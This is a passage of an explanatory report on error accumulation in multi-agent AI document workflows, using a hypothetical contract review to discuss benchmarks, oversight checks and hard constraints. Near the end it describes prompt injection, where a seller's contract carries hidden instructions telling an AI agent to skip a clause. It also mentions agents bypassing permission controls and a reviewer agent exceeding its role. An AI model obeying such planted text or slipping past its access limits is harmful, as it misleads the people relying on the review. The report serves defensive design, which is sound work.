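The three strongest models lost 25% on average by the end, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50%. Early results predicted later ones poorly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two interactions but nearly 16 points apart after 20.

The top systems had lost about 25% of the content after 20 interactions, with the losses concentrated in a few bad edits. IT Brew's *can you block the breach*, a trade newsletter, reported that these systems "corrupted data about one-quarter of the time", but the figure measures lost content, not how often an edit went wrong. Laban and colleagues defined a critical error as a drop of at least ten points in a single round trip. About 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT 5.4's contained at least one, and these errors caused more than 80% of each model's total loss. Many documents therefore remained in good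 condition while others were badly damaged, and a user who checked one or two early edits could easily have seen nothing wrong.

The type of damage also changed as models improved. Deletion accounted for 70–73% of the loss for two of the weakest models, but only 22–27% for the two Claude models, which mostly altered content rather than deleting it. This makes the stronger models' mistakes harder to spot. If an agent dropped six clauses from a list of 46, a lawyer could notice by counting the entries, but if it reworded six, she would have to read the clauses to find out.

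### What the test measures and leaves out

DELEGATE-52 measures how well content is preserved, which is only part of following a request. A half-completed forward edit might be easier to reverse and so earn a better score. To see how common partial edits were, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 judge 12,409 editing steps. It classified 16.7% as partly executed, meaning that the model had attempted some aspects of the instruction but not others. This looks much like the dropped condition in the contract review. Laban and colleagues chose the sample to cover the whole range of scores, so the rate in ordinary use may differ.

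The documents were small, at about 3,000 to 5,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). In a separate test in five domains, GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens but 59.9 on those of about 10,000. An 18-page contract, the average length in *CUAD*, is probably closer to the larger size. Removing irrelevant documents from the prompt raised GPT 5.4's final score from 71.5 to 77.8. Models also tended to do worse on natural prose than on repetitive or highly structured text, which is a concern for contract work. Python code was the only domain in which most models scored at least 98 after 20 interactions.

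The buyer's agents have no need to rewrite contracts repeatedly, which these results suggest would cause a loss of more than 25%. Twenty successive edits to the same document are therefore a poor model of this work. The extractor leaves the original file untouched, and a lawyer can go back to it, so the danger is more limited. The reader may alter the text when it converts a scan, and the reviewer and report writer may each introduce errors when they reproduce a clause that should stay unchanged. The scores of 94 to 97 after two interactions are closer to this situation, though they come from editing tasks that were harder than copying.

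Nobody inspected the documents between edits either. At an approval gate, the run stops until a person accepts or corrects the result. Such a check might have caught a critical error before the next edit built on it. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test, not a measure of task success or user satisfaction. The note adds that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops, orchestration and specialised tools. This is plausible, but the note gives no figures for how much they help.

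The most disputed result is that models scored lower when given tools. In the main experiment, the models had to write out the complete edited document each time. The researchers also tested four GPT models with a basic harness (software that connects a model to its tools) that let them read files, write files and run code. Final scores fell by about 6 points on average, and by 3 points for GPT 5.4. The models made roughly eight to twelve tool calls per task and processed two to five times as much input, which may have made it harder for them to keep track of the document.

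Simon Willison, a software developer, objected to this test in the Hacker News discussion *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*. He argued that reading a file and writing it out again is the same risky procedure with an extra step. Many editing tools let a model replace one specified phrase and leave the rest of the file alone. The models in the test could have done this by running code, but GPT 5.4 used code for only 45% of its edits and GPT 4.1 for 10%. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their harness was not optimised. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adding tools does not by itself protect a document, but only weak evidence about systems whose tools prevent a model from rewriting text it has no reason to change.

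The tested version of GPT 4o finished on 14.7, and the tested version of GPT 5.4, which came only 16 months later in March 2026, finished on 71.5. If progress has continued at a roughly similar pace, models released since then will lose less than the 25% that Laban and colleagues measured, at least on documents of the same size.

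## Whether errors grow as agents pass work along

In DELEGATE-52, documents lost a little more of their content with almost every round trip. Agents that pass work to one another could do similar damage to a contract review, for example if the reader's misread "80 days" went through the other three agents and into the report. The main argument for limiting autonomy generalises from cases like this:

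1. Every step has some chance of introducing an error.
2. Later agents mostly accept what earlier agents give them.
3. The system catches few errors before the run ends.
4. A longer run without supervision is therefore more likely to end in a wrong result.
5. In high-stakes work, a wrong result costs more than the extra autonomy saves.

If all of this is true, organisations should limit how far a system can go before a program or a person checks its work.

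### The arithmetic of long runs

Let e be the probability that a step introduces an error, and n the number of steps. If nothing repairs an error once it has occurred, the probability that a run contains no errors is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

The table shows the result when 2% of steps contain an error. In the last column, a check after every step catches 80% of these errors and the system fixes them, so 0.4% of steps leave an error behind.

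| Steps | Error-free runs, no checks | Error-free runs, a check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 96% |
| 30 | 55% | 89% |
| 100 | 13% | 67% |

The 2% and 80% figures are illustrations, not measurements. They show that a step that looks reliable by itself can still make a long run unreliable, and that checking during the run helps most when the run is long.

Over 30 steps, the checks cut the chance of a failed run by 34 percentage points, from 45% to 11%, so they are worth having if they cost less than about a third of what a failure costs. A buyer that could lose the target's largest customer would easily meet that condition, but someone who wants a rough summary of news articles might not.

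Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step does not change the chance of a mistake at another. Errors probably cluster in difficult documents, in which case the formula underestimates the share of error-free runs. For example, half the contracts might be clean digital files, on which the agents never err, and the other half poor scans, on which 4% of steps go wrong. The average error rate would still be 2%, but about 65% of 30-step runs would be free of errors, compared with the formula's 55%.

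However, a reviewer that uses the same model as the extractor may misread a blurred clause in the same way, and it will then catch fewer than 80% of the extractor's errors. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026), a theoretical preprint, proves limits on how many errors can pass a double check, including when the errors are correlated. Developers would have to measure the correlation in their own system before using these limits.

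The formula also assumes that every error ruins the result and is never corrected. In a real review, a misspelt company name may do no harm, and a later agent that opens the original page may correct a wrong date. Experiments are needed to measure how often later agents correct errors rather than pass them on.

### Compounding in repeated edits

In DELEGATE-52, each edit began from the previous result, not the original, and nobody corrected anything between edits. These conditions closely match the premises of the pessimistic argument.

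Its scores measure how much content survives, but the same reasoning applies. If each round trip preserves the same share of the remaining content, a model that scores 96.8 after one round trip should score about 72 after ten (0.968¹⁰ ≈ 0.72). The table compares these predictions with the scores Laban and colleagues measured.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Predicted after 20 | Measured after 20 |
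|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72.2 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 55.0 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 55.6 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39.4 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 41.1 | 48.3 |

All 19 models finished above the score predicted by constant compounding. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best, stayed close to the prediction for the first 12 interactions, after which it scored 83.9 against a predicted 82.3. It lost only three more points over the last eight interactions, compared with the ten that constant compounding predicted.

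One likely reason is that the edits repeated. Most of the work environments had fewer than ten editing tasks, so the researchers went through them in a shuffled order and then started again. An edit that has already destroyed the tips at the end of a recipe can't destroy them again. The timing fits, since an environment with five tasks begins to repeat them at the eleventh interaction. Laban and colleagues also found that rotating different edits did more damage than repeating one edit, as one would expect if repeated edits do less new harm.

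Averaging probably contributed as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at least 98 at the end in 11 of the 52 domains, so some documents barely deteriorated while others deteriorated quickly. The average across such documents falls fast at first and then slows, because the fragile ones lose most of their content early. If a quarter of the documents lost 12.8% of their remaining content in every round trip and the rest lost nothing, the average would be 96.8 after the first round trip and about 81 at the end, very close to the real result. But after 12 interactions it would be 86, compared with the real score of 83.9, so this simple mixture doesn't reproduce the whole curve.

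For all 19 models, the average score either fell or stayed level from each round trip to the next, so there is no sign in the scores that models repaired earlier damage. Without the original, a model would have had little basis for a repair.

Compounding an early score over twenty steps is therefore a poor way to predict the result, and for these models it always overestimated the damage. The experiment still supports the premise that damage accumulates when nobody checks the work. The slowdown is not very reassuring if it happened partly because less undamaged material remained.

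### When later agents correct earlier ones

A chain of agents can also reduce errors. Jamshidi and colleagues ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten general-knowledge topics, including photosynthesis, the Roman Empire and black holes. The first agent answered a prompt. Each later agent received the prompt and all the earlier answers, and wrote a new version.

In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. In the two-agent chains, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345. Factual accuracy, a separate score for agreement with reference facts, fell from 0.789 to 0.769 in the three-agent chains.

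The researchers also tracked individual claims from one answer to the next by matching each claim with its closest counterpart. The later agent corrected 35.2% of the claims, made 19.4% less wrong, left 21.3% as wrong as before, and made 7.3% worse. It deleted 11.4%, and in 3.8% of cases it distorted or needlessly removed a claim that had been correct. The small remainder changed meaning in some other way.

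Deletions help explain how hallucination and accuracy could both fall. An agent that removes every doubtful statement will leave fewer false ones, but it will also remove some true ones. In a contract review, an agent that dropped every clause it was unsure about could improve the hallucination score but reduce recall.

In the main runs, each model's average score matches the average for one position in the chain, so GPT-5.3 evidently always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The improvement might therefore come from ending with a more cautious model rather than from revision.

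A comparison of all six possible orders helps to separate these explanations:

| Last model in the chain | Final hallucination score | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-70B | 0.263 and 0.271 | 0.772 and 0.769 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286 and 0.304 | 0.776 and 0.781 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326 and 0.338 | 0.789 and 0.791 |

The choice of last model clearly mattered, but the score also dropped when the model stayed the same. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it wrote the first answer and scored 0.08 to 0.09 lower, which is better, when it revised the work of two other models. That drop is a little over half of the drop in the main runs. GPT-5.3's accuracy was almost the same in both positions, which suggests that most of the accuracy loss in the main runs came from ending with LLaMA-3-70B.

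Revision by other models therefore seems to have helped, at least over three agents. Jamshidi and colleagues also describe chains of five and seven agents, and runs in which they would plant an error early and track what happened to it, but they report no results for either. Their study can't show whether the improvement continues in longer chains or gives way to the kind of degradation seen in DELEGATE-52.

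The topics matter even more for document work. Training data covers photosynthesis extensively, so a later agent can recognise a mistake about it without looking anything up. But training does not teach a model that contract 112 allows 30 days for termination, so an agent that is told 80 has no reason to doubt it unless it opens the page.

### Planted errors in financial analysis

Singh and Pawar, in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted errors in a setting much closer to contract review. Four agents analysed financial documents from the FinanceBench benchmark in sequence, with no checks between agents. The researchers automatically inserted 346 false statements at the first stage and measured how many GPT-4o could detect at each stage.

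GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the errors at the first stage but only 50.9% at the fourth, and 23.7% reached the final output undetected. Singh and Pawar attribute this to errors changing form. For example, a false revenue figure goes into a calculation and produces a false growth rate. The next agent writes that growth is accelerating, and the last one approves this as a conclusion. By then the original figure may no longer appear in the text, and a reader checking the conclusion has to reconstruct the calculation.

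The chance that an error escaped detection at a handoff rose accordingly, from 24.6% at the first handoff to 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third. A check of the finished report barely helped, reducing the share of surviving errors by only 2.3 percentage points compared with no check at all. When the researchers used the same verification tools at every handoff instead, 16.2% of the errors survived, compared with 58.4% under the final check. (This 58.4% evidently counts survival more broadly than the 23.7% above.)

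These results support early checks more strongly than the simple formula does. The formula gives a check the same 80% chance of success wherever it takes place, but in this system the same error became harder to find as the work progressed. A team that can run only one check should probably put it straight after the first agent.

They also suggest that the buyer's request is safer than it might look, because the lawyers asked for exact quotations. Each clause should reach the report unchanged, with a page number. A request to summarise the target's exposure to customer losses would be riskier, because the agents would turn clauses into counts, counts into estimates, and estimates into advice.

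The researchers chose what kind of error to plant, and it may be easier or harder to detect than the mistakes models make unprompted. The experiment also began with an error already in place, so it measured how errors survive but not how often they occur.

Jamshidi and colleagues found that errors shrank, while Singh and Pawar found that they became harder to find. These results are compatible because the agents had different tasks. In Jamshidi and colleagues' study, each agent rewrote the same answer on a familiar subject with the original prompt available, whereas in Singh and Pawar's, each agent turned the previous one's output into something new. The premise that later agents accept earlier output is therefore too broad. It is more plausible when an agent cannot check what it receives, such as when the reviewer receives the reader's text but not the scan.

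### Teams compared with single agents

When agents split up work, they can pass on one another's errors or catch them. Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, compared the four multi-agent architectures with single agents on six benchmarks of multi-step tasks. They tested 260 configurations using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave each configuration the same tools and a comparable computing budget.

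The effect depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, centralised teams raised the average success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, independent agents lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70%. Results on the other benchmarks fell between these two, and the average change across all benchmarks and team architectures was −0.3%.

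The researchers used the logs to explain the contrast. In the financial task, one agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and had too little room left to examine it in depth. In Minecraft, the agent looks up a recipe, moves the materials and crafts the object, and each action depends on the one before. Teams split this short job into artificial pieces and used their budget on messages. The 70% loss is weak evidence that errors multiply between agents, because the agents also had less capacity left for the task.

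Contract review has features of both tasks. The 300 contracts are largely separate, so several agents can read them in parallel, like the financial analysts. Within one contract, however, the extractor depends on the reader and the reviewer depends on the extractor. The results support dividing the contracts among agents, but they give little reason to split the work on each contract into more stages than it needs.

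#### What the 17.2 and 4.4 measure

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures cannot be ratios of wrong answers. A single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, so even a team that failed on every task would have failed less than twice as often.

The two figures are estimates from the tokens in the agents' traces. They are meant to capture how much extra work arises when coordination goes wrong. The researchers define a separate task-level measure, which is simply the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's:

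A = (1 − success rate of the team) / (1 − success rate of the single agent)

The table applies this formula to their average success rates.

| Architecture | Success rate | Failures relative to a single agent | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
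| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Independent agents thus failed about 18% more often than a single agent, and centralised teams failed about as often as a single agent. Kim and colleagues put the task-level ratio at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, a little higher than these averages imply, but both estimates are far below 17.

The trace-level factor is also a poor guide to which architecture works best. Decentralised teams have a worse factor than centralised ones but failed slightly less often. Independent agents have by far the worst factor, yet they beat the single agent by about 57% on financial analysis. In the researchers' statistical model, the factor had no significant relationship with success after controlling for other features of the system (p = 0.658).

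The study has more direct evidence on catching mistakes. In teams where an orchestrator or other agents compared the results, the factual error rate was 22.7% lower on average than for single agents, and 31.4% lower on financial analysis. Among independent agents, whose outputs nobody compared, it was 4.6% higher. One common error was losing track of a fact established earlier in the task, which single agents did in 15.8–25.2% of cases and centralised teams in 8.3%. These figures support the premise that errors get through when no part of the system checks for them. But the teams that made fewer factual errors did not complete more tasks on average, perhaps because they used so much of their budget on coordination.

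#### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents helps little or hurts performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This makes sense because a capable agent leaves fewer mistakes for the others to correct, while the overhead of coordination remains. On the software engineering benchmark, where single agents averaged 52.2%, every team architecture did slightly worse.

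The exact threshold deserves less confidence. The researchers call diminishing returns their most robust finding, but the result that best survived their statistical checks was a different one, that teams do better on tasks where single agents also do well. The effect that directly tests for diminishing returns was only suggestive after they corrected for testing many effects at once. Their data also contain an exception, a benchmark of office tasks on which a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time and decentralised teams succeeded 66.4% of the time.

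The study's full statistical model explained about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations held out of the fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A simpler version, using only the language model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little. The full model was better at choosing between designs, and picked the best architecture for 87% of the held-out configurations. But those configurations came from the same six benchmarks, and the model predicted success rates poorly on a benchmark left out of the fitting. A law firm could reasonably conclude from this study that the structure of the task matters more than the number of agents, but it shouldn't use the model to forecast its own error rate.

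### Whether stronger models end the argument

Long runs become safer as models make fewer mistakes. Cutting the error rate per step from 2% to 0.2% would raise the share of error-free 30-step runs from 55% to 94%, without any checks. In general, a tenfold reduction in errors allows runs about ten times as long at the same risk. A limit on autonomy that was sensible for one model could therefore be stricter than a more accurate successor needs.

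The experiments partly support this. The strongest models in DELEGATE-52 preserved several times as much content as the weakest. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at least 98 after 20 interactions in 11 domains, where there is a fair case for letting it work longer, but it scored lower in the other 41. Kim and colleagues found that success rose steadily with model capability, with no sign that the gains sped up among the most capable models they tested.

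Better models may also weaken the case for using several agents. If extra agents help less when a single agent is already good, an organisation could use fewer of them and have fewer handoffs where errors slip through. It would still have to decide how long the remaining agent should work alone.

A stronger model may not make up for checking too late. The best model that Singh and Pawar tested, Qwen3.5-397B, detected 87.0% of the planted errors at the first stage, compared with 72.0% for GPT-4o. They did not measure its detection rate at the fourth stage, but they estimate from their model of the process that it would fall to 60–65%, because the errors would have changed form by then. A system that kept every original figure beside the conclusion might do better.

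Longer tasks could also offset the gains from better models. The fixed workflow for the buyer's contracts, for example, takes 901 calls. If 0.2% of the calls introduced an error and none of the errors were corrected, about 84% of reviews would contain at least one. At 0.02%, about 16% still would.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what the mistake would cost. In the earlier example, checking each of 30 steps reduced the chance of failure by 34 percentage points. With an error rate of 0.2%, the same checks would reduce it by less than five points, from 5.8% to 1.2%. They would be worth paying for only if they cost less than about a twentieth of what a failure costs. The buyer's lawyers would probably still pay to check the contract with the target's largest customer, but perhaps not the office cleaning contract.

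## How organisations limit what agents may do

Organisations that already use agents mostly keep their runs short and decide the order of the work in advance. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) provide the fullest evidence in *Measuring Agents in Production*. They interviewed the teams behind 20 systems, 14 in full production and six in a late pilot, and collected 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. For the survey, they focused on 86 systems that had reached either stage. Every question was optional, so most of the figures rest on fewer than 86 answers.

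| Finding | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Developers set the sequence of tasks in advance | 80% | 20 interviewed teams |
| The system runs at most ten steps before it needs its user | 68% | 60 survey respondents |
| The system runs at most four steps before it needs its user | 47% | The same 60 |
| The system may take minutes or longer to respond | 66% | 53 survey respondents |
| The main users are the organisation's own employees | 52% | 67 survey respondents |
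| The system retrieves confidential or sensitive data | 69% | 29 survey respondents |

A system may take only a few steps because it has finished, rather than because somebody imposed a limit. The 68% is therefore an upper bound on the share of teams that deliberately limit their agents to ten steps. In interviews, the reasons given for setting limits were complex problems, unpredictable planning by the agent and the need for a timely response.

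The interviewed teams fixed the order of tasks mainly to keep control of the system and to let experts oversee it. Many were also automating a business process that already had a set order. Only one team let its agent explore freely. That agent converts software to a newer version of Spark, a data-processing system. It works in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the real environment, and rigorous automated tests check the result, but few document systems could rely on such tests.

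The closest case to contract review is a system that helps clinicians obtain an insurer's approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent decides how to complete each task, but it can't skip one or change its objective. The team has good reason to keep the process predictable, because it learns about some mistakes only later, from financial losses or delayed approvals.

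The survey has several weaknesses. Pan and colleagues recruited through their professional networks, at events and on social media, and most of the interviewed teams are in the Americas. They relied on developers' accounts and did not audit the systems. Even with a random sample of 60, the 68% figure would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, and some may have loosened their limits as models improved. Pan and colleagues present their findings as qualitative evidence, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

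The survey also can't show how much the limits help, because the researchers did not rank the systems by performance or compare them with systems that had failed. The plain-language summary published with *Measuring Agents in Production* nevertheless claims that "the best agents are deliberately simple". The researchers did find that prototypes and research systems tended to run for more steps than deployed ones. Teams may have cut back autonomy before release to make their systems more reliable, as Pan and colleagues believe. But the researchers compared different systems at one point in time, so the more autonomous prototypes may instead have been built for different tasks, or cautious managers may never have approved them.

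### Hard and soft constraints

Suppose the buyer's lawyers don't want any agent to send e-mail. The developers could write "do not send e-mail" in the prompt. This is a soft constraint, a limit that the model may fail to follow. They could instead leave e-mail out of the agents' tools, so that the software rejects any request to send it. This is a hard constraint, a limit that code outside the model enforces and the model's output cannot override.

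Among 33 deployed systems in the survey, about 12% had prompts longer than 10,000 tokens. The interviews suggest that prompts grow this long as developers add guardrails, exceptions and company policies. Each addition is another instruction that the model may miss while following the others.

Hard constraints are more dependable, but they only work for things that code can check. For example, it is easy to check in code whether an agent has called the e-mail tool, but hard to check whether the extractor has found every change-of-control clause.

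### The contract review as a state machine

A fixed workflow is a hard constraint if a program decides what happens next, and a soft one if the prompt lists the tasks in order. Developers can design such a program as a state machine by defining the states a piece of work can be in, the transitions allowed between them, and the condition for each transition. The program blocks any other transition.

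For the buyer's request, each of the 300 contracts could have its own state:

| State | What happens | Allowed transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The reader turns the file into text | To *extracting* if every page has text; otherwise to *with a lawyer* |
| Extracting | The extractor copies the clauses that qualify | To *reviewing* |
| Reviewing | The reviewer compares the entries with the source pages | To *closed* if it accepts them; back to *extracting* after a first or second rejection; to *with a lawyer* after a third |
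| With a lawyer | A lawyer corrects the entries or marks the contract as unresolved | To *closed* |
| Closed | The program locks the entries | None |

The report writer starts when all 300 contracts are closed, and the run stops when the program has saved the report. If an agent makes one model call each time it visits a state, a run in which every file is readable takes at least 901 calls. The maximum is 2,101, because the extractor and the reviewer can each work on a contract up to three times.

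This design would keep the agents from drifting into reporting only on customer contracts. The program holds the list of 300 and doesn't start the report until it has accounted for each one. It can also copy the lawyers' original request into every prompt, so that no agent depends on another's summary of it. The extractor can't send an entry straight to the report writer, because no transition connects them.

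The design does much less about errors within a state. The program guarantees that a review takes place, but a model gives the verdict. If the extractor and the reviewer both overlook section 14.2 of contract 112, the contract will close with an empty record.

A state machine also has no response to a situation its developers did not foresee, such as a reference in contract 112 to a side letter stored outside the 300 files.

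### Step budgets

A step budget limits how many model and tool calls an agent may make. The program that runs the agent counts each call, and at the limit it ends the run or hands the work to a person. The limit of three reviews per contract is a small step budget. Pan and colleagues found that teams commonly capped steps or model calls to keep response times down, usually setting the cap by rule of thumb.

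Organisations can limit the number of steps agents take with a counter in code, which is a hard constraint, or with an instruction such as "finish within ten steps", which is a soft one. Both are meant to stop agents from repeating themselves indefinitely, as when an extractor and a reviewer keep passing the same clause back and forth, but agents can still make mistakes before they reach the limit.

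A budget can also cause omissions. If the review reaches its limit after 240 of 300 contracts and the report writer presents the results as complete, the lawyers will not know that 60 are missing. The program should attach a list of unfinished contracts to whatever it delivers.

The effect of a step limit depends on whether it applies to the whole review or to each contract. If the agents had to stop for a lawyer after every ten steps of the review, they would interrupt her about 90 times in 901 calls. If the limit were ten steps per contract, the basic sequence of three calls would never reach it. Two companies that both report a ten-step limit may therefore be supervising their agents very differently.

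### Narrow tools and read-only access

Developers can give each agent only the tools its task requires. The extractor might have two, one that opens a page of a contract and one that saves an entry. When the model requests a tool, the software checks that agent's list and refuses the request if the tool isn't on it. This hard constraint would stop the extractor from writing to a supplier to renew a contract.

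It would not stop an agent from misusing a tool it has, as the reviewer did when it wrote replacement clauses in its comments. The developers could prevent this by limiting the form of the reviewer's answers, so that its tool accepts only a verdict and a reason from a fixed list.

Read-only access lets an agent open files but not change them. Six of the interviewed teams relied on it. One team's system diagnoses failures in online services. The agent writes bug reports and proposes repairs, and engineers decide whether to make the repairs. Read-only access is a hard constraint if the document store itself rejects changes from the agents' account.

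Read-only access protects the original contracts from the kind of gradual damage that Laban and colleagues measured, but the reader agent can still alter the wording in the agents' own copies when it converts a scan. Read-only access also doesn't guarantee confidentiality, because an agent that can send messages could disclose what it has read.

Three other teams let their agents make changes only in sandboxes. One of these agents rewrites and tests code in a copy of the real system, and the team merges the changes after software has verified them. This arrangement suits code better than contracts, because a lawyer would have to check a rewritten contract herself.

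### Wrapper interfaces

A company's document system may offer functions for searching, moving, sharing and deleting files across the whole business. One interviewed team put a wrapper, its own layer of simpler functions, between the agents and tools like these. The agents can use only the wrapper and never see how the underlying tools work.

In the contract review, a wrapper could offer the extractor a single function that takes a page number. When the extractor requests page 14, the wrapper looks up which contract is in the *extracting* state, adds that contract's number to the request, confirms that the page exists, and returns the text labelled "contract 112, page 14". The extractor can't specify a different contract, so it can't open contract 113 by mistake and file the clause under 112.

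The wrapper strictly limits which pages the agent can open, but the agent may still misread the right page. The wrapper can also introduce errors. If it counts the cover sheet as page 1 and the printed contract does not, every page reference in the report will be wrong by one. Because this error is consistent, a lawyer who checks a few entries is likely to notice it.

### Permissions copied from the user

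Another team gave its agents the same access rights as the person using them. When a lawyer starts the review, the software attaches her identity to each request, and the document store returns only the files she could open herself. If the store checks every request, this is a hard constraint that prevents people from using an agent to read files that are closed to them.

The lawyer's permissions may be much broader than the task requires. A partner might be able to open the files of hundreds of other clients, none of which the agents need. A stricter rule would let the agents open only those of the 300 contracts that she has permission to open.

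The team told the interviewers that the approach remained difficult, because agents could bypass the controls when tools and documents had conflicting permissions. For example, if an administrator's account had built the search index, the search tool might return passages from a restricted file that the document store would not open for the lawyer's agent. A restriction therefore holds only if every tool enforces it.

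### Rules enforced during the run

Some limits depend on the circumstances. An agent may be free to finish its work in general, but not while contracts are still open. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, developed a small programming language for rules like this. Each rule names an event that triggers it, one or more conditions to check, and a response. In this language, a rule for the contract review might read:

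```
rule @unfinished_review
trigger agent_finish
check contracts_still_open
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The developers would also write a short function, `contracts_still_open`, that checks the list of 300 contracts for any that are still open. When the agent tries to finish, the software calls the function. If any contract is open, the software pauses the run and asks a lawyer whether to proceed.

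Wang and colleagues define a rule as r = (η, P, E), where η is the triggering event, P is a set of conditions and E is a sequence of responses. When η occurs, the software applies the responses if p(u, τ) is true for every condition p in P, where u is the user's request and τ is the record of the run so far. It can intervene before an action, after an action has produced a result, and when the agent declares the task complete.

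The language has four kinds of response. The software can stop the run, ask the user, carry out an action that the developers specified, or tell the model that it has broken a rule and let it choose a correction. The first three are hard constraints, provided the conditions are right. The last is partly soft, because the software forces the model to reconsider but lets it make the new decision.

Wang and colleagues tested the rules on agents that write code, control household robots and drive cars. They gave the code agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these (79%). The researchers report that the rules caught over 90%, which is consistent with the data if one excludes two categories in which, on inspection, the agent's programs lacked the fault the instruction had asked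 for. The rules then flagged 333 of 364 programs (91%).

The rules also raised false alarms. The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 to be harmless. In the robot tests, the rules eliminated every hazardous action, but the share of safe tasks that the robot completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. This small loss of useful work may be acceptable if it prevents hazards such as the robot pouring water on a laptop.

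These results are encouraging for known dangers. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they then tested, so the experiment provides little evidence about failures that nobody expected. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules from a few examples instead, the rules caught 87% of the risky code in new cases. None of the tests involved documents. Rules could reliably control which files an agent opens or when it may finish, but a rule against incomplete clauses would need a condition that recognises them, and recognising them is most of the original problem.

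### Instructions hidden in documents

The extractor's prompt contains both the developers' instructions and the text of a contract. The model processes them as one sequence of words, and nothing reliably prevents it from treating a sentence in the contract as an instruction. If a contract contained an instruction for AI systems to ignore a certain clause, the extractor might follow it. This is called prompt injection. In a company purchase, the seller provides the documents and may benefit if the buyer overlooks something.

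Developers can train models to resist prompt injections or use filters to detect them. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) regard both defences as useful but unable to guarantee safety. They recommend assuming that the model will sometimes be fooled and designing the system so that untrusted text cannot trigger a harmful action after an agent reads it.

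One such design fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The assistant first commits to two actions, reading the calendar and e-mailing the boss at a stated address. A malicious calendar entry can still change what the e-mail says, but it can't add a third action or change the recipient, because the software runs only the planned actions.

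*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to this design, adds that software can check the plan against security policies before anything runs. It also warns that the design is "no panacea". The plan offers no protection if the malicious text is in the user's own request, for example when a lawyer has pasted in a paragraph from one of the contracts.

The state machine for the contract review applies the same idea more strictly, since developers write the plan before the run. A sentence in contract 112 can't make the system send an e-mail or skip contract 113, but it could still cause the extractor to leave out section 14.2, which may be the most damaging outcome for the buyer.

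Isolating each contract can confine the damage from a malicious instruction to that contract. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a design in which a separate model reads each file and returns only a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no. A malicious file can then falsify the answer about itself but can't affect how any other file is read. If a single agent read all 300 contracts in one long session, an instruction in the first could influence how it read the other 299.

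The lawyers, however, want quotations, and a quotation can carry a hidden instruction to the next agent. Another design addresses this risk with two kinds of model. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never receives untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's findings under a label and passes only the label to the privileged model.

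In the contract review, the report writer could put a label such as "clause 112-A" where a quotation belongs, and a program could insert the stored text afterwards. The report writer would then not need to read the clause, which would protect it from hidden instructions and prevent it from accidentally rewording the text. The reviewer would still have to read the clause to check it, but the developers could give it no tools and accept only a verdict from it.

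*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends fixed plans to systems in which agents call other agents. Each agent's plan depends only on trusted information, and the instructions one agent gives another may not contain untrusted text. These plans combine into a single plan for the whole system, determined by the user's request and other trusted inputs. Documents can still influence which planned branch the system follows. In the state machine, for example, a misleading sentence might persuade the reviewer to accept a bad entry and close the contract, but it could not add a path that skips the lawyer.

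### The case against rigid workflows

All these limits reduce what a system can do. Reid and colleagues note that agents cope with more variation than a set plan does, but are often less reliable. Fixed procedures have been used for a fairly long time in this young field. A well-known example is MetaGPT, a multi-agent framework from 2023. Xia, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Parallelism Meets Adaptiveness*, credit it with better planning and programming, but criticise it and similar systems for typically relying on static roles or a one-way flow of control.

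Xia and colleagues built a more flexible system to analyse 10-Ks, the annual reports that US companies file with the securities regulator. An agent that meets a difficult legal paragraph can pass it to a compliance specialist. Later agents can send work back to earlier ones, and all the agents share a memory. In the full version, several agents also attempt the same task when it is ambiguous or critical, and an evaluator picks the best answer. The researchers compared this system with a static one with fixed roles, and with an intermediate version that lacked only the parallel attempts.

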